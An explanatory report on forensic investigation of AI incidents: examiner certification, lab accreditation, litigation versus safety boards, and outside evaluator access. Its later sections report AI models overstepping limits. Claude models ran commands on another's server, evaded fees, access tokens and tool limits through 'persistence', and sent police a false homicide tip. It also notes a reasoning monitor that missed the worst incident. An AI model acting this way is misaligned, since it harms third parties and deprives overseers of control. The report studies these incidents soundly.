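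American courts already reason in this way about drugs. When *Daubert* went back to the appeals court, the judges wanted evidence that the morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, because only then would the drug be the more likely explanation for any one child's injury. The same threshold applies to the document, because the share is more than half only if *p₁* is more than twice *p₀*.

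The expert should avoid naming a single cause. As the Tempe report shows, several factors can each have been necessary, and which deserves the most attention depends on whether the reader wants to punish somebody, compensate a victim or repair the system. The court can make that choice if the expert's report lists each factor, the comparison that supports it and the factors nobody could test. For the advice firm's assistant, a careful conclusion might read: "With the recorded context and the same model version, the assistant requested the transfer in 140 of 200 runs. When we replaced the document, it did so in 3 of 200. In our opinion the document was a cause of the request. We had no access to the model's training and cannot say whether the training was also a cause."

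## Certifying people and accrediting laboratories

When a court hears an expert's opinion on why an AI agent made a transfer, it can rarely check the work, so it also considers who did the work and where. Certification formally recognises that a person is competent, and accreditation that an organisation, such as a laboratory, meets a standard. A licence is a government's permission to practise a trade, and working without one is illegal. None of these guarantees the others, so an accredited laboratory may employ examiners who have no certificate.

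### What an examiner's certificate tests

IACIS, the association that began training police examiners around 1990, awards the Certified Forensic Computer Examiner (CFCE) certificate. The certificate dates from 1999 and grew out of an earlier one in examining computers that ran DOS, Microsoft's operating system before Windows.

According to IACIS's *Certified Forensic Computer Examiner (CFCE)*, candidates for the certification first solve four practical problems, with 30 days for each and a coach to guide them. If they pass all four, they have 30 days to examine a hard drive alone, then 14 days to answer 100 questions on digital forensics. They need at least 80% on both parts, and holders must requalify every three years. The syllabus includes file systems, data recovery, the traces Windows leaves and how to present findings.

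An examination that lasts weeks is closer to casework than a two-hour paper is, but it is easier to cheat in. IACIS relies on a notarised declaration that nobody helped the candidate. Its *Certification Policy v4.6* (2025) also forbids one person from chairing both the coaching and examining committees.

Courts also need a reason to trust the certifier. In 2012 the Forensic Specialties Accreditation Board, which assesses organisations that certify forensic specialists, accredited the CFCE programme. It renewed the accreditation in 2017 and 2022, and the current term ends in 2027. The programme follows ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. IACIS describes the CFCE as the only accredited certificate in digital forensics, and its newer certificates for phones and advanced Windows work are not accredited. IACIS counts about 1,800 CFCE holders worldwide, far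 fewer than the estimated number of digital forensics laboratories in the United States alone.

Software companies began to offer their own certificates in the late 1990s. The EnCase Certified Examiner (EnCE) certificate is for people who use EnCase, the program at issue in *Williford*, and it tests both examination methods and use of the program (Zahadat, 2018, *Lack of Oversight and Credentialing Process for Digital Forensic Investigators*). Vendors' courses typically last two to five days and spend most of that time on the tool, according to *Educating the Next Generation of Cyberforensic Professionals* (Pollitt and Craiger, 2014). Pollitt and Craiger consider this training necessary but far short of what a professional needs to know. They had helped to develop some of the competing independent certificates, but the Casey Anthony case supports their point. Somebody had to decode the raw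 records by hand to find out which of two programs was wrong, and skill with either program would not have been enough.

### Licensing examiners as private investigators

Some American states treat digital examiners as private investigators. *Bridging the Gap (Part 1)* (Zahadat, 2025) lists Georgia, Maine, Texas and the District of Columbia as requiring an investigator's licence, and says Texas extended the requirement to computer repair technicians. Indiana and North Carolina decided against requiring a licence, and in 2011 Virginia exempted certified examiners who work as expert witnesses. The sources for the list date mostly from 2010 to 2012, so some of these rules may have changed.

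In 2008 the American Bar Association urged states to support certificates based on technical competence rather than require these licences. This was good advice, because a private investigator's licence is little evidence that somebody can interpret a file system. If Texas still defines the work so broadly, a researcher hired to examine an AI agent's logs there might also need an investigator's licence.

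### Accrediting the laboratory

Accreditation assesses the organisation an examiner works for. The accreditation board of the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors recognised digital evidence as a sub-discipline in 2003, according to *The History of the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence* (Whitcomb, 2005). SWGDE had drafted its rules with this board in mind. The board accredited its first digital unit the same year and had accredited 73 by 2013. It later merged into ANAB, a larger accrediting body.

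American laboratories mostly seek accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It requires competent staff, validated methods, suitable equipment, good records, continuing checks on results, and managers who answer for quality. SWGDE's *Overview of the Accreditation Process for Digital and Multimedia Forensic Labs* mentions an alternative, ISO/IEC 17020, which is for inspection bodies and puts more emphasis on professional judgement.

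Accreditation covers only the activities that a laboratory has asked the accrediting body to assess, and these are often the simpler ones. In April 2019, 47 organisations in the UK held accreditation for some kind of digital forensics. Of these, 43 held it for copying computer drives but only 16 for analysing what was on them. Lawyers should therefore check which activities a laboratory's accreditation covers.

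### England and Wales make it compulsory

England and Wales have gone furthest in requiring accreditation. The Forensic Science Regulator, an official who sets quality standards for forensic science in criminal cases, first published codes of practice in 2011. The regulator expected digital units to gain ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation by October 2017 but had no legal power to enforce this, and most missed the deadline. The regulator's January 2021 annual report said compliance in digital forensics was still "increasing slowly", according to Forensic Focus' *Lessons Learned In Digital Forensics Standardization*.

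Gary Pugh became regulator that May. He later told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that when he asked whom he regulated, nobody knew, because there was no list (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave the regulator legal powers, and a statutory code came into force in October 2023. Experts must now declare whether they have complied with the code and, if not, explain what they did to control the risk. The opposing side can use a failure to comply to argue that a court should exclude the evidence. The regulator can also issue a compliance notice to an organisation whose work creates a substantial risk to investigations or trials.

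The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026) estimates what share of cases organisations handled in compliance with the code:

| Activity | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and analysing data from storage devices | 19% | 33% |
| Recovering and processing CCTV footage | 22% | 59% |
| Specialist video work | 2% | 19% |
| Technical audio work | 9% | 2% |
| DNA analysis, for comparison | Over 90% | 99.99% |

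The rise from 19% to 33% may not be a real improvement. The 2023 figure for the whole activity was based on one part of it, while the 2025 figure counted cases across all the parts. An interim survey for 2024 gave 37%. The largest rise was in CCTV recovery, where the regulator accepts a police training framework as an alternative to accreditation. This lighter requirement may have increased compliance, but the regulator accepts the same framework for audio work, where the figure fell.

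A low figure also doesn't mean that most of the work is bad, because a unit accredited for copying drives but not for analysis may report itself as non-compliant. In the 2025 survey, 58% of the units that examine storage devices said they had validated their methods, and 71% said their practitioners were competent, down from 83% and 94% in 2023. But the 2025 survey reached more police units outside the main forensic departments, and Pugh told the Lords that some of those units had been ignoring the rules.

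By July 2025 the regulator had issued no compliance notices. Lawyers had made few challenges to admissibility under the Act, which Pugh attributed partly to the backlog of criminal cases. The Act has made non-compliance much more visible but has had few direct consequences so far.

### Does ISO/IEC 17025 suit digital work?

Critics say the standard suits a laboratory that makes the same measurement thousands of times, such as blood alcohol level. A digital examiner may get a new phone model one week and a new version of its operating system the next, and each may require fresh validation. One critic called the burden of validation "near unmanageable". Another, Peter Sommer, recommended a combination of several standards for copying data, state-backed certificates for individuals, and court scrutiny in each case. Some critics accept accreditation for copying data but not for interpreting it.

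In *Quality Standards for Digital Forensics*, Tully, Cohen and colleagues set out these objections and reply to them. The standard specifies what a laboratory must achieve and lets the laboratory decide how. An accreditation doesn't specify software versions, so a laboratory with a sound procedure for checking updates can install one without waiting for an assessor. The regulator's codes also allowed a laboratory to use a new method before accreditation, as long as the customer knew how far the method had been validated.

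According to data from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accrediting body, its assessors made 61 initial assessments of digital units between 2015 and 2018 and found an average of 49 faults per visit that the unit had to correct. Fourteen assessments ended with no accreditation or a narrower one than the unit wanted. Accreditation took an average of 19 months from application.

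Many of the faults concerned paperwork, but others could have affected a trial. One unit reported its results in a spreadsheet format that holds at most 65,536 rows, without considering whether the data would fit. Another unit's records and its software log listed different people as having copied the same drive. In a third, the manager who assessed staff competence lacked the technical competence to do so. Most of the faults in validation arose because units had tested a tool but not the whole method in which they used it.

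On 29 later visits to accredited units, the assessors found an average of 20 faults. Tully and colleagues conclude that accreditation leads to measurable improvement. This is good evidence that units followed the standard more closely, but it doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes in casework. The later visits also may not have covered the same units. The study's lead author was the regulator at the time, and another author worked for UKAS. A better test would be to give accredited and unaccredited laboratories the same evidence with known answers, much as NIST did with individual examiners, and compare their results.

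Accreditation doesn't always prevent serious failures. Pugh told the Lords about a company that tested drivers' blood for drugs. It was fully accredited and apparently complied with the code, yet his investigation led to the withdrawal of 1,700 prosecutions. The company had reported the problem itself, as the code requires. A good quality system should at least make people more likely to notice and admit failures.

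Cost is the other main complaint. The chief executive of UKAS, Matt Gantley, told the committee that its fees are about £6,000 a year for the smallest providers and most often about £20,000. A sole trader may not be able to afford that, though a police force can. The fees don't cover the laboratory's own work on validating methods, testing staff and writing procedures, and Tully and colleagues had no reliable estimate of what that work costs. Gantley said that laboratories choose their own management systems, so they are responsible if those systems are bureaucratic. This is only partly convincing, because a small firm that fears failing an assessment has good reason to document too much.

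Lord Drayson, a committee member, said other witnesses had reported that many practitioners left because they could not meet the requirements with the money available. In February 2026 the committee concluded that the market for many forensic services had collapsed, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog* reports. Accreditation may have contributed, but so may the prices police forces pay. The current regulator, Marc Bailey, said many complaints about the burden were anecdotal and he was struggling to find robust evidence.

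The regulator has nevertheless conceded part of the critics' case. The code does not yet apply to experts who review other people's forensic work, often for the defence. Many of them are sole traders or very small businesses, and the regulator warns in its annual report that regulation could "fundamentally undermine the viability" of their services. The other safeguards in digital forensics depend on an opposing expert who can repeat the work. If accreditation improved the prosecution's laboratories but drove out the people who check them, courts might end up with less reliable evidence.

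The rules are still changing. A second version of the code took effect in October 2025 and added cell site analysis, which estimates a phone's location from the masts it used. In February 2026 the regulator's digital advisers discussed how well some of the standards fit digital work and whether assessors were consistent. One said that units sometimes put effort into validation that is out of proportion to the risk. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group Minutes 2 February 2026* (2026) mention a possible new version of the code in 2027. In June 2026 the regulator suspended the April 2027 deadline for accrediting crime-scene work, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 01-2026* (2026).

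Front-line police officers are harder to accredit. Pugh expects that every detective will need to recover data from devices, and he thinks putting each of them through accreditation would be too onerous.

### What exists for AI in 2026

Auditors can certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that do this auditing. This gives courts and customers some assurance that a certified company's auditors were competent to assess its management. But a company can hold a valid certificate even if nobody outside it has ever examined why one of its models did something harmful.

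Professional certificates have a similar gap. ISACA, an association for information systems auditors, offers a certificate in AI auditing to people who already hold an audit qualification. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers one in AI governance. Both use multiple-choice examinations, so neither requires candidates to reconstruct an incident from evidence, unlike the CFCE, which does so through practical problems.

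The American government has also asked companies to hire auditors. Companies made voluntary commitments in September 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to start without them. Auditing a company's controls also differs from investigating an incident.

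### The argument for certifying AI incident investigators now

Someone who wants to create a certificate for AI incident investigators today could argue as follows:

1. Incompetent investigations of AI incidents do serious harm.
2. There is a stable body of knowledge that a competent investigator should have.
3. An examiner can test whether a candidate has it.
4. Somebody will insist that investigators hold the certificate.
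5. So a suitable organisation should start certifying them now.

The first premise is well supported in older forensic work and probably holds for AI incident investigation too. According to Zahadat, Gene Morrison, a British fraudster, posed as a forensic expert for about 26 years with invented qualifications and gave evidence in more than 700 cases. AI incident investigation has no comparable record of harm, mainly because there have been few investigations. But investigators can easily make mistakes, such as reusing one random seed for every replay, and a company that believes the resulting report may switch a dangerous assistant back on.

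The second premise is only partly true. Preserving evidence, reading an agent's logs and calculating how many replays to run all rest on established knowledge. Methods for examining a model's internal activity lack this foundation, because tools that find planted faults may fail on natural ones. A certificate in those methods would mostly show familiarity with recent research.

IACIS once certified people in DOS and changed its examination when computers changed, and Pollitt and Craiger found that the independent digital certificates require remarkably similar core knowledge. A supporter could cite both facts in reply, but nobody can yet check an explanation of a model's choice as directly as an answer about DOS. DOS stored files in the same way on every machine, so candidates and examiners could check an answer by reading the bytes.

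Organisers can test candidates on the established part. They can run an agent through known actions, give candidates the disk and ask what the agent did. The CFCE's format of coached problems followed by an unaided one would work well here. Questions about causes are harder to set because they would rely on planted faults, which have the same weaknesses here as in tests of tools.

The fourth premise is the weakest. England and Wales have a regulator, an Act of Parliament and a statutory code, yet about two thirds of cases involving storage devices are still handled without full compliance. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents but sets no qualifications for the investigators. The White House accord is voluntary. American judges can admit an expert without a certificate, and they should still question an expert who has one.

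Employers might create demand for certification without a law, as they did for certificates such as EnCE. Pollitt and Craiger recall that vendors' certificates were at first the only ones available outside government. If no independent body offers a certificate for AI incidents, the companies that make the models may offer their own and end up certifying the people who investigate them, which is the best argument for not waiting too long to set up an independent one.

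The premises therefore support a narrower certificate than the one proposed. An organisation such as IACIS could start testing now whether examiners can preserve and read AI agents' records, perhaps as an addition to an existing certificate. The test should leave out methods that draw findings from a model's internals, because a court might take the certificate as proof that those methods work. Meanwhile, experts who give findings of cause could make a declaration like the English one, stating which of their methods they have validated, on what kind of system, and how they dealt with the risk of using unvalidated methods.

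## Who investigates, and with what access

Even a certified examiner in an accredited laboratory needs access to the evidence. With a seized laptop, both sides can usually have the same forensic image, as in Rona Wilson's case, so neither has to rely on the other's description of it. But an AI model and most of its logs usually stay on the servers of the company that runs it, so the party most likely to be blamed also controls the evidence. A lawsuit over a car crash in Florida shows what can happen as a result.

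### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students, he dropped his phone, reached down for it and ran a stop sign at 65 mph. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

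Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective, and wanted to know what the system had detected before the crash. Within minutes of the impact, the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of video and other data, then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data.

The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that they got the data anyway by enlisting a hacker, known online as greentheonly, to decode the contents of a chip from the car. He found the file's content, which was still on the chip despite the deletion. Tesla later acknowledged in court that it had held the data on its own servers all along, and said that it had made a mistake and had not thought the data was there.

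According to Quimbee, the data showed that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, which no eyewitness could have told the jury.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

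Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby that supports Tesla, argues in its July 2026 brief that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and that the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Both arguments concern what Tesla should pay, and neither changes the fact that the plaintiffs needed a hacker to get data that Tesla already had.

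They could hire a specialist because the chip was in the car. A client of the invented advice firm has no damaged device to take to a specialist, so if the provider says that its logs of the conversation are gone, the client may never learn that the provider was mistaken.

### How a safety board works

The plaintiffs' experts in *Benavides* were helping a court decide who should pay. A safety board investigates to prevent future accidents. The best-known example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reconstructed the Tempe crash. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected road, rail, pipeline and marine accidents.

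Federal law lets NTSB staff enter an accident site, inspect records, test wreckage and issue subpoenas. The NTSB cannot fine a company or change a safety rule. It publishes a report stating the probable cause and makes recommendations, which the recipients may reject. If the attorney general concludes that the event may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI's investigation takes priority.

The NTSB has too few specialists to understand every aircraft and train, so it invites organisations to join an investigation if their products or staff were involved and they can supply technical expertise. It calls this the party system. The parties help to collect the facts and may propose findings, but the NTSB writes the analysis without them. Its rules exclude lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Parties must get permission before they release information from the investigation.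 In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had publicly discussed the evidence before investigators had vetted it. The NTSB could still subpoena Tesla's records.

To encourage companies to be open, a federal statute bars any part of an NTSB accident report from being "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". The NTSB's regulations apply this ban to the report that contains its conclusions, including the probable cause, but litigants may use the investigators' separate factual reports. NTSB employees may testify about what they observed but may not give expert opinions. A jury in a damages suit can hear how fast a car was going and what its software recorded, but not what the NTSB concluded was the probable cause of the crash.

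A weakness of the party system is that it lets the manufacturer help establish the facts but excludes the victims' experts. In a 1999 study of the NTSB, the research institute RAND warned that parties facing large lawsuits have conflicts of interest, and recommended that the NTSB rely more on independent experts.

### Which model suits AI incidents?

Litigation has the advantage of an opponent with a strong reason to keep looking. Tesla's mistake might have gone unnoticed if only officials with other cases to handle had asked for the data. A court can also order a company to produce evidence, punish it for destroying evidence, and award compensation to the injured. The NTSB has only part of a court's power to order evidence, and it can't punish companies for destroying evidence or award compensation.

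But a lawsuit requires someone with a loss large enough to sue over. When OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki, nobody had an obvious claim, although investigators could have learned a lot from the case. Litigation is also slow. More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the verdict, and in that time an AI developer would replace its models many times. Many suits are settled confidentially, so other developers learn nothing from them.

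A board could start investigating within days and look at near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A board could also direct its recommendations to whoever can act on them. Ezell and colleagues note that if text planted on a web page misled an agent, the developer could screen inputs better and the company using the agent could block the website.

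The objection to copying the NTSB is that an AI board would depend on the manufacturer even more than the NTSB does. Aviation investigators can take a broken part to their own laboratory. To replay an incident, AI investigators may have to use the provider's servers and trust the provider to load the right model. The NTSB already relied on the manufacturer in the Tempe investigation, where Uber ran the crash data through its newer software and reported the result. An AI board would also have to decide what counts as one event. A plane crash has a time and place, but an AI failure can recur across many deployments, and Sidhu and colleagues list whether that is one incident or many as an open problem.

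The ban on using the board's conclusions has drawbacks too. A client who lost money because of the advice firm's assistant would have to pay an expert to re-establish a cause the board had already found. In aviation this is bearable because claimants can use the factual reports. The equivalent for AI would be the recorded context, the model version and the replay results, much of which providers regard as their most confidential information. If the board barred claimants from using its facts as well as its conclusions, they would be worse off than with no board, because the provider could answer every request by pointing to the official inquiry.

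On balance, a board is the better choice to investigate an AI incident first, because the evidence disappears quickly and many important incidents have no claimant. The board should have the power to demand evidence and to order a provider to preserve the model. Its conclusions could be inadmissible in damages suits, as the NTSB's are, but courts should be able to get the facts.

The United States has tried a weaker version for hacking. From 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reviewed major cyber incidents but could not issue subpoenas. Its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service shows that such a board can help correct the public record. Microsoft had published a likely cause in September 2023 and told the board in November that this account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated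 questions from the board. The board existed under an executive order, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 in the middle of another inquiry, so an AI board would be safer if it were established by statute.

Recent proposals describe parts of such a system. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues recommended that companies that develop or deploy agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agents' tools, and give them to investigators on request. They observed that public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which seldom include sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. In 2026 Sidhu and colleagues drafted monitoring guidelines and a standard reporting template. Soon after the Hugging Face hack, METR published an outline of the questions an external investigation should answer and the access it might need.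 A board could use these proposals, but they don't specify who would appoint it or what would happen if a company refused a request.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

For now, a company usually investigates its own AI incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several. Its Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

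The best-documented case began on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

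Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published its report on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

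The police, as outsiders, could check part of this case against their own record of the submission. They could not check what instructions the model had received, whether it had sent similar messages elsewhere or why Anthropic's monitoring had missed it. In the other cases the public can check even less. Anthropic notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names and some details from the public, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but they leave readers with only the company's word that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

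Fortune reported Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This fits the evaded fees and limits well, but it explains the murder tip poorly, because no instruction ruled out using the form and nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic may have a fuller explanation, but an outside investigator would want to examine the run before accepting that the tip was persistence.

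### How reliable is a company's search of its own logs?

Anthropic's earlier investigation of its models' break-ins shows that an internal search done in good faith can still miss incidents. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August, assembling material for METR led Anthropic to discover the gap before METR had asked any questions. Anthropic then found a fourth incident, from January.

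The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Few outsiders could afford such a search even if they had the data, but it relied on one of the company's models to recognise misbehaviour by others. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the worst of the four incidents because, after reading the model's reasoning, the monitor also concluded that nothing real was at stake.

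Automated searches miss incidents in ordinary operation too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, so a company that looked only at its own alerts would have missed them.

Anthropic also changed its first explanation. In July, it said the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it, and that they had acted recklessly. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed. It deserves credit for publicly correcting a more flattering account, but readers of the July report had no means of finding the error.

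Anthropic also published the full transcript of the most serious incident, so anyone can read what the model wrote and did, and dispute the company's interpretation. A critic would also need the same version of the model to reproduce Anthropic's replays of the edited transcript.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The terms differ from those of earlier reviews mainly in who controls publication. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it.

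On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), employee-like access for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied six people with equipment and workspace. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop tools for understanding models' internals.

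| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of that report only | Anthropic could veto or redact; it made no redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Nearly what an employee can see | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | Whatever falls within each organisation's agreed scope | Each publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |

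Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous of these. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

A company that loses its veto can still withhold its evidence from the public. METR staff also worked at Anthropic from August to October to assess how fast its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, and that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. It redacted nothing from the review based only on the risk report. Greater access probably explains the difference, because evaluators who see more secrets have more that a company will want to remove. Readers then get a better-informed conclusion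 but see less of the evidence behind it.

Redaction may be tolerable in a public risk assessment, where readers can decide how far to trust METR, but it would be a serious problem in court. An expert witness hired for a US federal civil case must ordinarily disclose the facts and data they considered, so that the other side can challenge them. An evaluator who had to withhold most of the best evidence could not meet this requirement.

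Evaluators also need to be independent of the company. Anthropic says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents, so it doesn't need a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's permission to get access. A company might also worry that an evaluator won't keep its secrets safe. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

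### Does this access cover incidents?

Outsiders have investigated incidents, but under separate agreements made after the event. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined OpenAI's Hugging Face hack. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in late August, about a month after the hack became public. In September Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's four break-ins. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, and the two sides could agree to extend it.

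These are real investigations, with better access than a claimant's expert could expect. The embedded arrangements announced since then are mainly for assessing risk, though evaluators who already know a company's systems and staff would have a head start after an incident. None of the published terms gives an outsider a general right to open an inquiry if the company objects. The NTSB, by contrast, doesn't need an airline's consent, and Tesla was still subject to the Mountain View investigation after it left as a party.

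The agreements also give no access to anyone outside them. The Philadelphia police could not use METR's contract to send their own examiner to Anthropic, and neither could a company whose server Claude had entered.

### What a claimant or a defendant could obtain

If the advice firm's client sues the model's provider in a US federal court, the client can request relevant documents and data, and can ask to test or sample them as well as copy them. The client's expert could therefore ask for the recorded context, the version history and a set of replays. A judge would weigh the cost of these requests against the value of the case, so a claim over a few thousand dollars is unlikely to justify an elaborate experiment. If the client sues only the advice firm, the client can still subpoena the provider, but courts give more protection to those who are not parties to the case.

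None of this helps if the evidence no longer exists. A company must preserve relevant data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a company that deletes its logs on a regular schedule before anyone complains has usually done nothing wrong. Federal judges can impose the harshest penalties for lost electronic data, such as telling jurors to presume the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. The client should therefore write to both companies immediately and ask them to keep the logs and the exact model, before the provider retires the model.

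Providers will object that a model's weights are too valuable to hand over, but courts already have ways to let experts examine evidence without giving them a copy. In software patent cases, an opposing expert often reads the source code on an isolated computer in a locked room. In prosecutions over child sexual abuse images, US law forbids giving the defence a copy if the government offers ample opportunity to examine the material at a government facility. A judge could similarly let an expert replay an incident on the provider's premises without removing the weights. The expert should choose the tests and record the results, and would need some proof that the provider had loaded the right model.

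A subpoena to METR for an unredacted report would be harder to enforce, because judges can refuse or limit subpoenas that would expose trade secrets or that seek the opinions of an expert whom neither side has hired for the case. Asking the company for the underlying records would usually be better. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack may be an early test of how much of that evidence a court will order a developer to produce.

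Someone facing criminal charges has fewer options. Suppose prosecutors accuse a user of hacking a website, and the user says an AI agent did it without instructions. The prosecution must disclose favourable evidence it holds, but it won't hold the provider's logs unless it has asked for them. The defendant can seek a subpoena, but must generally identify specific items that are relevant and admissible. That is difficult for someone who doesn't know what the provider recorded, just as a subpostmaster could hardly ask for the record of a particular Horizon bug.

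The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon strengthen claimants' position. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. Under such a rule, a company that wrongly told a claimant it had no crash data would risk losing the argument about the defect. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss, so the advice firm's client, whose money went into a fraudulent product, could not use it.
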